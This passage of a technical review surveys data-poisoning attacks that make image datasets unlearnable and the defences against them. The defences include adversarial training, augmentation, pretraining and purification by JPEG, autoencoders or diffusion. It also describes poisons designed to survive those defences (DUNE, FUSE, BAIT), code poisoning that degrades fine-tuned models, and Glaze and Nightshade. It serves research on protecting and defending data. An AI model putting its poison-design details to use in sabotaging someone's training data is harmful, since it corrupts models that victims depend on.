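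Tao and colleagues also calculated the effect of adversarial training in a simple model with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, and many weak features average only +0.01 and −0.01. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier is right 92% of the time. A poisoner with a budget of 0.02 can shift every weak feature to indicate the wrong class. The best classifier for the poisoned data then gives the weak features negative weights, which cancel out the strong feature on clean data, and it is right only 50% of the time. Adversarial training with the same budget makes the weak features useless, because the search can reverse any of them. The resulting classifier uses only the strong feature and is right 84% of the time, so it recovers most of the lost accuracy but gives up the real information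 in the weak features.

### Results and costs

Deep networks show much the same pattern. Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on fully poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, with both budgets at 8/255. As a control, they also trained it with random noise of the same size added to the images:

| Poison | Ordinary training | With random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
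| DeepConfuse | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
| Class-targeted adversarial examples | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| The same, one pattern per class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| Noise that lowers a trained network's loss | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| The same, one pattern per class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| Random class-wise noise | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

Random noise barely helps, so the search for the worst change is essential. With adversarial training, the poison lowers accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points compared with clean data. The training method itself lowers accuracy by 9.4 points, whether or not the data is poisoned. A variant called friendly adversarial training, which uses less extreme changes, reduced this loss to about 7 points.

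Fowl and colleagues compared adversarial training with other ways of training a ResNet-18 on their class-targeted poison, again with all of CIFAR-10 poisoned at 8/255:

| Training method | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.01% |
| Differentially private training | 24.61% |
| Mixup | 15.86% |
| Gaussian smoothing (blurring) | 11.94% |
| CutMix | 10.09% |
| Cutout | 8.11% |
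| Random noise | 6.55% |
| Ordinary training on clean data | 94.56% |

Mixup brought accuracy back to almost 60% against sample-wise error-minimising noise, but that is little evidence that it works against other attacks. Differentially private training caps the length of the gradients and adds noise to them, so that no single image can influence the model much. It has helped in some tests against targeted attacks, where the poisoner depends on a few influential samples. Limiting each image's influence is much less useful against a whole-dataset attack, because every image contributes a little to the same misleading pattern.

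Adversarial training reduces accuracy more on difficult data. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on the full ImageNet falls from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training, even though the data is clean. Training also takes roughly eleven times as long with a ten-step search, which needs ten extra gradient calculations before each parameter update.

A smaller training budget reduces the loss of accuracy and is often enough. Tao and colleagues tested this with a limit of 0.5 on the total length of the perturbation. The best training budget was about 0.4 for the two optimised class-wise attacks and 0.25 for their sample-wise versions, while about 0.1 removed most of the effect of random class-wise noise. The theorem's guarantee does not apply at these budgets, so a victim who relies on them assumes that the poisoner did not prepare for adversarial training.

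### Noise designed to survive adversarial training

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, made that preparation. Error-minimising noise gives each published image a low loss, but adversarial training searches the surroundings of the image and finds points where the loss is high again. Fu and colleagues therefore look for noise that keeps the loss low in the surroundings too. They solve

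minimise over θ: the average of min over δᵤ, max over δₐ, of L(F(xᵢ + δᵤ + δₐ; θ), yᵢ).

The poisoner chooses the noise δᵤ within a budget ρᵤ. The second perturbation, δₐ, imitates the victim's search within a budget ρₐ. If ρₐ is at least as large as ρᵤ, the imitated search can reach δₐ = −δᵤ, which restores the original image, so the noise can never bring the worst-case loss below the loss on the clean image. The poisoner's budget therefore has to exceed the training budget they want to withstand. This is the condition in the theorem by Tao and colleagues, seen from the poisoner's side.

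The noise also has to remain effective after the random crops and flips of normal training, so Fu and colleagues average over many of these changes while computing it. The averaging reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on fully poisoned CIFAR-10, with a training budget of 2/255, from 91.69%, almost as high as on clean data, to 25.41%.

Their strongest setting used noise of 8/255, designed for a training budget of 4/255. A ResNet-18 trained with this budget reached 48.16% accuracy, compared with 89.51% on clean data and 88.62% with ordinary error-minimising noise. The result depended on the victim's network. Accuracy fell to 40.65% for a ResNet-50 and 65.23% for a VGG-16, but a DenseNet-121 reached 81.48%, less than two points below its accuracy on clean data.

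Robust noise still has to cover nearly the whole dataset to work. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 reached 88.09% accuracy. Adversarial training on the clean fifth alone reached 79.41%, so deleting the poisoned images would have lowered accuracy by almost nine points. However, ordinary training reaches 87% to 88% on mixtures with 80% of the older poisons, so adversarial training adds little when a fifth of the data is clean. It is mainly useful when nearly all the data is poisoned.

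Fu and colleagues stopped at a training budget of 4/255. Zhu, Miao and colleagues went up to the full 8/255, with all of CIFAR-10 poisoned at 8/255 and a ResNet-18 as the victim:

| Poison | Ordinary training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| Adversarial examples | 11.21% | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
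| Autoregressive noise | 17.41% | 92.45% | 89.81% | 87.09% | 84.54% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 22.94% | 30.64% | 39.45% | 81.91% | 85.99% |
| Stable error-minimising noise | 14.78% | 19.41% | 29.77% | 86.82% | 85.99% |
| ENTF | 91.96% | 81.38% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
| Mutual-information attack | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

Robust error-minimising noise and stable error-minimising noise both stop working at a budget of 6/255. The stable version is a successor trained against random changes instead of worst-case ones. Some figures for small budgets are uncertain. At 2/255, Fu and colleagues measured 90.53% for class-targeted adversarial examples, while Zhu, Miao and colleagues reported 22.48% for adversarial examples. The two teams may have used different versions of the attack as well as different training procedures.

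ENTF, an attack that Wen and colleagues published in 2023, targets adversarial training. It lowers the accuracy of an adversarially trained network by 9.4 points at 8/255, but hardly affects a network trained in the ordinary way. A victim with a few clean test images could train both ways, keep the better network, and lose almost no accuracy.

The attack in the last row is harder to counter. Zhu, Miao and colleagues designed it to lower the mutual information between clean and poisoned features. While a surrogate model trains on the poisoned images, their method pushes its features for images of the same class closer together and those for different classes further apart. Generating the noise for CIFAR-10 took about 3.6 hours, roughly one and a half times as long as error-minimising noise. Even with the full training budget of 8/255, accuracy was 14.5 points lower than on clean data. This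 doesn't contradict the theorem, which would be satisfied if the worst-case loss on the poisoned images also stayed high. Against every other attack they tested, the victim could reach more than 85% accuracy with either ordinary training or adversarial training at a suitable budget.

### Training on the worst of several augmentations

Adversarial training makes only small changes to each image. A victim can also make much larger changes that leave the object recognisable, such as swapping colours or distorting the brightness. UEraser, which Qin and colleagues published in 2023, produces several versions of each training image by applying random combinations of three operations. One changes brightness and contrast in cloud-like patterns, another shuffles the colour channels, and the third applies a randomly chosen standard operation, such as a rotation. Like adversarial training, UEraser then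 trains the network on the version with the highest loss. Versions in which the shortcut survives tend to have a low loss, so this procedure favours versions that destroy it.

In tests by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, UEraser lowered accuracy on clean data by only about one point, compared with nine for adversarial training at 8/255. It restored accuracy to 91.41% on data poisoned with error-minimising noise and 93.32% on data poisoned with autoregressive noise. Cutout, CutMix and Mixup did not exceed 28% on the same poisoned sets. UEraser did less well against attacks designed to withstand adversarial training, reaching 69.63% with robust error-minimising noise and 67.14% with the mutual-information attack. There is also no theorem guaranteeing that it works, because nothing ensures that the clean image is among the versions it tries.

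UEraser depends on a small set of operations that its designers picked by hand. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tried to find the augmentations automatically, choosing from up to 18 operations:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the poisoned data until it relies on the shortcut, then freeze it.
2. Use gradients to adjust the mixture of operations so that this network's loss rises, with penalties for changing the picture too much.
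3. Train a new network for 200 passes with the resulting augmentations. During the first 50 passes, train on the worst of several versions, as UEraser does.

Dang and colleagues tested whether the gradients helped by comparing their method with random choices from the same operations. On error-minimising noise, the gradient search gave 80.0% and random choice gave 77.29%. On neural tangent attacks, after a search on that data, they gave 85.88% and 80.28%. UEraser's three operations gave 83.88% and 90.21% on the two attacks under the same training procedure, so the larger search did not produce a better defence.

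Augmentations found on one kind of poison may not suit another. When Dang and colleagues searched for augmentations on data with error-minimising noise and applied them to data with autoregressive noise, accuracy was 22.10%, compared with 48.01% for randomly chosen augmentations and 89.36% for UEraser. This failure may matter less in practice, because a real victim has the poisoned dataset and can search on it directly. Dang and colleagues searched and tested on the same kind of poison for only two of their six attacks.

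The absolute figures for UEraser also depend on the training procedure. For error-minimising noise, Dang and colleagues measured 83.88% and Zhu, Miao and colleagues measured 91.41%. A poisoner can design the noise to account for known augmentations, as Fu and colleagues did for crops and flips. Dang and colleagues argue that a broad search would find operations the poisoner hadn't anticipated, but they have not yet tested this against a poisoner who knows their method.

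### Starting from a pretrained model

Most experiments on whole-dataset attacks start with a network whose parameters are random. In practice, developers often take a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and continue training it on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. Such a network already responds to features such as fur, wheels and wings, so it can connect them to the labels without first learning them. This reduces the advantage the perturbation has from being quicker to learn than those features.

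*When Priors Backfire* measured how much this helps on CIFAR-10 when every image is poisoned. The pretrained ResNet-18 came from ImageNet, and fine-tuning could change all its layers:

| Poison | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
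| Linearly separable patterns | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Game-theoretic attack | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

Pretraining nearly cancels the first attack, which targets both supervised and contrastive learning. Pretraining only partly overcomes the others, and does little against the game-theoretic attack, which uses a second network to generate the perturbations. The 84.10% for clean data is low for CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-18 normally reaches about 94% from a random start, so these fine-tuned networks may not show the best that a victim could achieve.

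The benefit of pretraining depends on the images used for it. With error-minimising noise, accuracy was 61.82% after pretraining on ImageNet, 48.58% after CIFAR-100 and 28.33% after pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell step by step as the experimenters replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones. Pretraining on relevant photographs in effect supplies clean data, although the photographs don't have to belong to the victim's own classes.

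A poisoner might respond by using a pretrained surrogate as well. With error-minimising noise this made little difference, lowering the victim's accuracy from 61.82% to 59.84%. BAIT, the attack proposed in reply, needs a pattern for each class that overrides the picture. To find these patterns, it alternates between two problems:

- Train a pretrained surrogate on images that carry their own class's perturbation and have the correct label.
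- Adjust the perturbations so that an image of class i with the perturbation of class j receives the label j.

The wrong class j changes over three stages. It starts as the class the surrogate most easily confuses with the right one, then becomes a random class, and finally the least similar class. The victim reached 23.68% accuracy with only the first stage, 20.60% with the first two, and 14.40% with all three.

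BAIT also worked on other pretrained networks, leaving a ResNet-50 with 14.82% accuracy, a DenseNet-121 with 20.32% and a VGG-11 with 22.14%. Mixup raised the ResNet-18's accuracy to only 21.08%. But BAIT uses a single perturbation for each class, and in other attacks that do this, the pattern has been easier to recover and subtract.

### Freezing the early layers

A victim can also freeze some of the pretrained layers, so that the poisoned data can't change them. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested this with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The network has four main blocks of layers, and it makes a great difference which of them stay fixed:

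| Poison, all of CIFAR-10 | First two blocks frozen | Last two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.54% | 93.42% |
| Autoregressive noise | 79.27% | 12.41% |
| Neural tangent attacks | 67.12% | 14.57% |
| Error-minimising noise | 64.93% | 43.15% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 45.76% | 24.83% |

The early blocks detect edges and textures, and the later ones combine these into objects. If the early blocks can adapt to the poisoned data, they can learn to detect the perturbation. *When Priors Backfire* similarly found that freezing the first block raised accuracy under several attacks, most of all the game-theoretic one, while freezing either of the last two blocks lowered it.

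Wang, Ni and colleagues think that frozen early layers filter out the perturbations. Perturbations contain relatively more fine detail than photographs, which consist mainly of gradual changes across the image, and the pretrained layers respond less to fine detail. In the first two blocks, the features of a clean image and its poisoned version had a similarity above 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

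To test this explanation, they pretrained networks with extra classifiers on the early layers, which forces those layers to respond more to the objects in each picture. As they gave these classifiers more weight, accuracy with error-minimising noise rose from 66.47% to 80.57%. That fits the explanation, although better early layers might also have raised accuracy on clean data.

Perturbations made with a pretrained surrogate can get through the filter if the poisoner has exactly the victim's starting parameters. Wang, Ni and colleagues reduced accuracy to 28% this way. With other pretrained parameters, accuracy was at least 45%. A poisoner who publishes photographs can't know which network a stranger will download.

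The paper's own attack is designed to keep early-layer features close to natural ones in networks generally. While the surrogate trains on poisoned images, a penalty keeps its early features similar to those that a fixed pretrained network computes from the clean images. The penalty compares which features occur together and ignores where in the image they occur. The perturbation then has to disrupt learning in the later layers, which the victim does train.

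Under this attack, a ResNet-18 whose early layers were pretrained on ImageNet and then frozen reached 32.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best of the seven older attacks in the comparison left it at 46.88%, and error-minimising noise left it at 65.19%. The new attack left the networks with the most strongly trained early layers at 55.29%. BAIT was not among the seven, so it is unclear which of the two 2026 attacks is harder to overcome by freezing layers.

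## Can the perturbation be removed from each sample?

Purification keeps every sample and tries to remove what the poisoner added. If it works, a victim whose whole training set is poisoned still has thousands of images to learn from, whereas deleting the poisoned samples would leave none. But the victim sees only the altered pixel values and doesn't know which part of each comes from the original photograph. Every purifier relies on some rule to separate the photograph from the perturbation, and every rule also discards part of the photograph. Researchers usually test purifiers with all the training images poisoned, and the accuracies below are for that case unless a lower poison ratio is given.

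### Greyscale and compression

The purifiers that need the least computation are ordinary image-processing steps. In 2023, Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed three, which they called image shortcut squeezing: converting images to greyscale, reducing the number of colour levels, and saving images as low-quality JPEG files.

Greyscale conversion replaces the three colour values of a pixel with one brightness value, typically

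0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.

If a perturbation raises red by 8 steps and lowers green by 4, converting the image to greyscale nearly removes it, because the brightness changes by only 0.04 steps. If it raises all three colours by 8, the brightness also rises by 8 and the conversion removes nothing. *DiffUE* (2026) describes greyscale as a remedy for noise specific to colour channels. Losing the colours does little harm on CIFAR-10. In tests by Yu, Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on clean images reached 92.74% accuracy in greyscale and 94.57% in colour.

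JPEG compression discards fine detail. It cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and writes each block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, ranging from a uniform patch to a fine checkerboard. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds to a whole number. With a step of 40, a strength of 15 rounds to 0 and the pattern disappears, while a strength of 130 rounds to 3 and is restored as 120. Fine patterns generally get larger steps, and lower quality settings enlarge all the steps. Many perturbations consist largely of weak, fine patterns, so they disappear before the outline of the pictured object does. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, caution that it is hard to say which of the discarded details mattered, because JPEG treats every block separately and can remove some coarse information too.

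JPEG is by far the most reliable of the three. Yu, Wang and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and measured an average accuracy of 82.64% with JPEG, 52.80% with fewer colour levels and 38.29% with greyscale. Heavy compression also lowers accuracy on clean data, to 85.47% in the same tests. A milder setting may be better. Zhu, Miao and colleagues compared quality settings on seven attacks, including their own mutual-information attack. Accuracy was between 79% and 83% at quality 10. At quality 30, it was higher for every attack, between 81.50% and 88.41%, and was 88.17% on clean data.

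Compressing every image makes little sense when many of them are clean. With 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, compression gave about 85% accuracy, whereas ordinary training on such a mixture reaches about 94%. With 80% poisoned, compression still gave about 85%, which is no better than ordinary training usually achieves.

### Projecting out the shortcut

Compression removes fine detail whether or not it belongs to the perturbation. Yu and colleagues had found that many attacks produce linearly separable perturbations, and a victim can use this to look for the perturbation itself. In orthogonal projection, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed in 2023, the victim first trains a linear classifier on the poisoned images. This gives one list of weights per class, or ten directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. The victim then finds ten perpendicular directions q₁ to q₁₀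 of length 1 that span the same space, and replaces every image x with

x − (q₁ · x)q₁ − … − (q₁₀ · x)q₁₀.

Projection removes everything in the images along those ten directions and leaves the other 3,062 unchanged, so a perturbation that lies within the ten disappears. The images also lose whatever the same linear classifier could have used to recognise them, but a deep network mostly relies on more complicated features. In tests by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, accuracy after projection was 88.82% on clean CIFAR-10 images.

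Projection can remove only what a linear classifier finds. Yu, Wang and colleagues consider it suitable only for linear patterns shared by a whole class, and say it also needs strong augmentation during training because it leaves some of the perturbation behind. In their tests on CIFAR-100, projection combined with augmentation reduced accuracy on clean data from 77.61% to 33.12%. Removing 100 of 3,072 directions seems unlikely to explain such a large loss, so the augmentation may be partly responsible.

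### Limiting how much information gets through

Yu, Wang and colleagues built a purifier from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and restore it. The encoder turns an image x into a mean μ and a spread σ for each of a set of numbers, called latents. The decoder receives latents z drawn at random from those distributions and produces a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

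Σ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · max(KLD(z, N(0, 1)), K).

The first term is the reconstruction error. KLD is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the latents is from a standard normal distribution:

KLD = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

An encoder that returned μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image would have a divergence of zero, and the decoder would get no information about the image. The more information the latents carry about the image, the higher the divergence. The divergence can reach the rate limit K without a penalty, and each unit beyond K adds λ to the loss. If K is low, the networks have to leave something out of the reconstruction.

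Perturbations are faint, so an autoencoder can drop them with little added reconstruction error. Yu, Wang and colleagues show that features which separate the classes well also require a higher rate to keep. For a feature with two equally common classes, let r be half the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within each class. After rescaling, the divergence of the feature from a standard normal distribution is at most ½ ln(1 + r²), and at least that amount minus ln 2. For r = 1, it is at most 0.35. For r = 10, it is at least 1.61. An effective shortcut needs a large r, so it is harder to keep under a tight rate limit. The calculation assumes normally distributed features and does not prove that a trained autoencoder will drop the perturbation, but the experiments agree with it. For the same loss of image quality, the autoencoder restored more accuracy than JPEG.

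Their full method, D-VAE, adds a second decoder. It predicts the perturbation from the latents and a list of numbers learned for each class, and trains by trying to match x − x̂, the part of the image that the reconstruction missed. The victim then purifies the dataset in two stages:

1. Train D-VAE with a tight limit (K = 1 on CIFAR-10) and subtract the predicted perturbations from the images.
2. Train a new D-VAE on the result with a looser limit (K = 3), subtract its predictions too, and keep the reconstructions of these images as the purified dataset.

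This procedure gave an average accuracy of 90.01% over eight attacks, compared with 93.29% on clean data processed the same way. Without the first stage, the average was 80.52%, mainly because linearly separable patterns and one-pixel shortcuts remained. D-VAE needs no clean images, but the victim chooses the limits using a rough idea of how large the perturbations are. With perturbations at least twice the usual size, average accuracy over five attacks was still 87.63%.

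The second decoder can also copy a perturbation. After training on only 1% of CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, it could perturb the other 99%, and a classifier trained on the result had 10.09% accuracy. This is useful to a data owner who keeps adding photographs, but it also shows that a perturbation can be learned from a small sample of protected images.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn noisy images into clean ones in many small steps. To purify a photograph, the victim adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. The model fills in what a natural photograph would probably look like, so it replaces fine detail in the original with plausible but invented detail.

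Adding noise is not enough by itself to counter the perturbation, since random noise during training barely helped in tests by Tao and colleagues. Purification also depends on the model having learned from images without the perturbation, so that it did not learn to restore the perturbation.

AVATAR, which Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie published in 2023, uses a diffusion model trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. In the comparison by Yu, Wang and colleagues, it averaged 84.67% accuracy over the eight attacks, with a low of 71.62% on one-pixel shortcuts. On CIFAR-100 it averaged 57.00%, no better than the 57.03% from choosing the best of the three squeezing methods for each attack.

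A victim who has all of CIFAR-10 in clean form can train the classifier on it, and so has little need for the defence tested in this experiment. Even a clean tenth of the dataset gives about 82% accuracy, close to what AVATAR recovers. Yu, Wang and colleagues similarly call diffusion purifiers impractical because of the clean data they require. Assuming that the victim has clean images is more reasonable if the images are unlabelled, since a diffusion model can still learn from them but a classifier can't learn the class names without labels. A victim might also download a diffusion model trained on similar pictures, though one is easier to find for frogs than for retinal scans. ECLIPSE, a diffusion purifier from 2024, needs less clean data because it starts with a small set of clean images and enlarges the set before training on it.

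*BridgePure* (2024) uses a different kind of leak. The victim obtains a few original images along with their protected versions, and trains a model to turn protected images back into originals. If the protection tool is public, the victim can create these pairs by running it on their own photographs, without knowing how it works. This assumption fits a company that wants to train on protected pictures. A hospital with sabotaged records has no such tool to run, so it would need to find some of the original records.

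### How the purifiers compare

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested many attacks and defences with the same training procedure. The table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on fully poisoned CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. COIN is a defence that applies random matrix transformations to the images, and it was designed to counter blurs such as those of CUDA. DUNE is the paper's own attack.

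| Attack | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | Projection | ECLIPSE | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 18.26% | 89.09% | 78.91% | 64.37% | 82.07% | 19.49% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 25.81% | 66.16% | 80.99% | 30.18% | 82.05% | 32.07% |
| Stable error-minimising noise | 15.94% | 31.94% | 81.58% | 15.99% | 85.82% | 24.22% |
| Class-targeted adversarial examples | 31.41% | 20.99% | 81.32% | 46.35% | 86.33% | 78.24% |
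| Self-ensemble protection | 9.42% | 9.66% | 81.12% | 12.58% | 82.59% | 48.10% |
| Random class-wise noise | 17.89% | 60.94% | 81.09% | 89.39% | 87.08% | 81.56% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 22.73% | 67.83% | 79.50% | 89.73% | 84.58% | 24.68% |
| Autoregressive noise | 11.68% | 38.87% | 81.33% | 29.45% | 87.16% | 33.67% |
| One-pixel shortcuts | 25.32% | 27.33% | 80.87% | 88.98% | 61.47% | 79.09% |
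| Game-theoretic attack | 11.71% | 89.52% | 79.34% | 88.33% | 85.60% | 18.82% |
| CUDA | 25.48% | 22.89% | 43.31% | 28.66% | 34.18% | 72.02% |
| DUNE | 13.26% | 10.18% | 28.88% | 12.81% | 57.49% | 19.21% |

For every attack in the table except CUDA and DUNE, at least one purifier restores accuracy to more than 82%. JPEG restores it to about 80% in all ten cases. Greyscale and projection work better than JPEG against some attacks but barely help against others, so a victim who doesn't know the attack would need some clean test images to choose a purifier.

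Individual figures are uncertain because results vary widely between papers. Greyscale restored 89.09% against error-minimising noise here but only 19.50% in the comparison by Yu, Wang and colleagues, who may have used a different form of the noise. For projection against autoregressive noise, three papers from 2026 report 13.03%, 29.45% and 84.69%. The low figures are easier to explain, since a linear classifier can't separate this noise well.

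The largest doubt concerns D-VAE. Wang, Zhang and colleagues retested it and AVATAR on a few attacks:

| Attack | D-VAE, original paper | D-VAE, retest | AVATAR, D-VAE paper | AVATAR, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 91.42% | 75.44% | 89.54% | 82.15% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 86.38% | 70.85% | 86.06% | 87.16% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 91.20% | 72.93% | 81.15% | 85.62% |

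D-VAE beat AVATAR on all three attacks in its own paper but did worse on all three in the retest. The retest may underrate D-VAE, because a purifier with two training stages is easy to set up badly. Other papers don't settle which result is right. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) probably copied their D-VAE results for clean data and four older attacks from the original paper, since the numbers match to the second decimal place.

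### Blurs and the defence made for them

Most purifiers fail against CUDA because its blur changes an image much more than the usual noise does. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured an average perturbation length of 6.63 for CUDA on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.49 for error-minimising noise. The blur also removes fine detail, so a purifier that removes more detail doesn't restore the image.

Their defence sharpens each image by a random amount. It multiplies every pixel by about 2.5 and subtracts about 0.375 times each of its four neighbours, which leaves the overall brightness unchanged. Because the weights vary between images, pictures of the same class no longer share one blur. The victim then splits each image into coarse and fine patterns, as JPEG does but for the whole image at once, and keeps only the coarsest 30%.

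| Treatment of CUDA images | Clean test accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 23.25% |
| Random sharpening | 29.01% |
| Removing fine patterns (coarsest 10% kept) | 37.48% |
| Fixed sharpening, then removing fine patterns | 72.60% |
| Random sharpening, then removing fine patterns | 78.53% |

Neither step achieves much alone. The random weights, the new idea, add only six points over fixed sharpening when each is combined with the filter. On 100 classes of ImageNet, filtering alone gave 40.84% accuracy and the full method 43.08%, far below the 81.76% for clean data. Kim and Sandoval-Segura ran CUDA with its default settings, so the poisoner could not choose blurs that withstand sharpening. They also report the share of patterns that worked best for each dataset, but a victim could find that share only with clean test images.

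### Attacks built to survive purification

The older attacks in the comparison predate most of these purifiers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed DUNE with such defences in mind. It changes each image in two ways:

- It adds a perturbation within 8/255 that moves the image towards a wrong class, three places down the list, much as Fowl and colleagues did.
- It shifts all the red values in the image by one amount, the green values by another and the blue values by a third. Every image in a class gets the same three shifts, which a search procedure chooses to push the class towards the same wrong label.

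The fine perturbation and the colour shift both use the average response of five versions of the surrogate, saved at different points in its training. JPEG removes fine detail but keeps the average colour of a block, so the colour shift survives. Greyscale removes much of the colour shift but leaves the fine perturbation. JPEG restored accuracy to 80.65% when images had only the fine perturbation, and greyscale restored it to 64.44% when they had only the colour shift. When images had both, accuracy was 31.18% with JPEG and 11.85% with greyscale.

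The comparison with the older attacks isn't quite fair, because the colour shift doesn't have to stay within 8/255. Wang, Zhang and colleagues limit it with three measures of image similarity instead. One of these penalises the shift only when the typical change exceeds about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual limit.

DUNE was also tested against victims who know how it works. Random colour shifts and random noise during training left accuracy below 30%. A simpler countermeasure, subtracting each image's own average from every colour channel, was more successful. It cancels a uniform shift, except where values have hit the end of the scale. When the victim did this and then applied JPEG, accuracy rose to 67.97%. The older attacks gave between 79% and 82% under the same treatment, so DUNE still does more damage, but much less than the 28.88% for JPEG alone suggests.

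Unlike DUNE, the FUSE attack by Cai and colleagues keeps its perturbation within 8/255, and it is designed to spread the perturbation over both coarse and fine patterns. While training the network that generates the perturbations, Cai and colleagues remove a random band of patterns from the poisoned image at every step, and the remaining patterns must still work as a shortcut. When a filter removed fine patterns from the finished images, a ResNet-18 trained on them had 10.13% accuracy, compared with 57.35% when the perturbations were generated without the random removal. Cai and colleagues also report accuracies of 12.23% after D-VAE and 10.50% after projection.

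FUSE is weaker against heavy compression. Cai and colleagues combined the filter with JPEG at different quality settings and describe the resulting accuracy as close to guessing over a wide range, which is true at quality 80 and above, where accuracy was at most 12.87%. At quality 10 it was 54.56%, compared with 82.24% for clean images treated the same way, and the victim can choose the setting. The poisoner in these tests had prepared for filtering, but the victim used existing defences and had not adapted to FUSE.

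None of these attacks was optimised directly against a diffusion model or an autoencoder, though work on adversarial examples suggests that this could be effective. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered test images to fool a classifier even after treatment by one diffusion purifier. Within a budget of 4/255, the same images fooled the classifier 80.4% of the time on average after other purifiers, including filters and JPEG. This result may not carry over to training data, because a perturbation there has to remain a usable shortcut after purification and throughout training, whereas this attack only has to fool a finished model.

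The victim benefits from moving second. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tools for protecting images, points out that an owner can't improve a perturbation after publishing the picture, while an opponent can keep trying new ways to remove it. The survey also finds that researchers have tested most protections mainly against opponents who adapt little or not at all. A photograph that resists every purifier available in 2026 may be easy to clean in 2028. Later purifiers matter less to a saboteur, because the attack only has to work until the victim has trained and deployed the model.

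## Who could alter every training sample in practice?

In experiments, researchers can poison a whole training set because they already have all of it. A real attacker has to reach every sample the victim will train on, including copies made years ago. This ranges from easy for the publisher of a unique dataset to impossible for anyone targeting text collected from the entire web.

### A dataset with only one source

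A hospital that releases the only large collection of scans of a rare disease can perturb every scan before release, and other researchers would have no unaltered scans to compare them with. A social media platform can do the same with new uploads. A saboteur would have to get the publisher's access, perhaps by breaking into the server that holds the files.

The publisher can't take back clean copies already in circulation, and even a small share of clean data defeats most whole-dataset attacks. A platform that starts perturbing pictures today is therefore too late for most ordinary subjects. It has a better chance with new subjects, such as the faces of people who join later. Zhang and colleagues found little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks in their survey of image protection, so it is hard to say how well such a scheme would work in practice.

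Owners of program code can try something similar. *FunPoison*, the method in *Train in Vain* (2026), alters programs so that they still work but make poor training material. Even after the altered code was automatically reformatted, models fine-tuned on it did worse than models fine-tuned on clean code, and worse than the same models before any fine-tuning. This happened at several poison ratios, so the owner may not have to alter every program. When half the programs were poisoned, a detector trained to find them flagged too much clean code to be useful.

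### One artist's pictures

A whole dataset can also be very small. Someone who wants to imitate an artist can take an image generator pretrained on a huge collection and fine-tune it on a few dozen of the artist's pictures. An artist who has perturbed every picture they put online controls that entire fine-tuning set, although they control almost none of the original collection. The same applies to photographs of a person, which tools such as Anti-DreamBooth are meant to protect.

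Glaze, from the University of Chicago, protects an artist's style. As *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024) explains, it compares the artist's picture with a copy in a different style, such as a charcoal drawing redone as an oil painting. It then looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x′)‖² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0).

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the copy in the other style, and Φ computes the features the generator uses. LPIPS measures how different the perturbed picture looks from the original, and α sets the penalty for exceeding the limit p. A person still sees charcoal, but a generator fine-tuned on such pictures learns something closer to oil painting. This resembles class-targeted adversarial examples, which also pair the features of one thing with the label of another.

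Nightshade, from the same developers, targets the samples of one concept. A poisoned picture might show a dog and have the caption "dog", while its features resemble those of a cat. Unlearnable examples are meant to make a classifier fail on every class, and usually have to fill nearly the whole training set. Nightshade needs far fewer pictures because even an enormous collection may contain few examples of a particular concept. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study of online opposition to AI, cite a result that fewer than 100 poisoned images can corrupt one prompt in the generator Stable Diffusion XL. *Nightshade* (2023) gives the example of Disney using the tool to protect its pictures of Cinderella.

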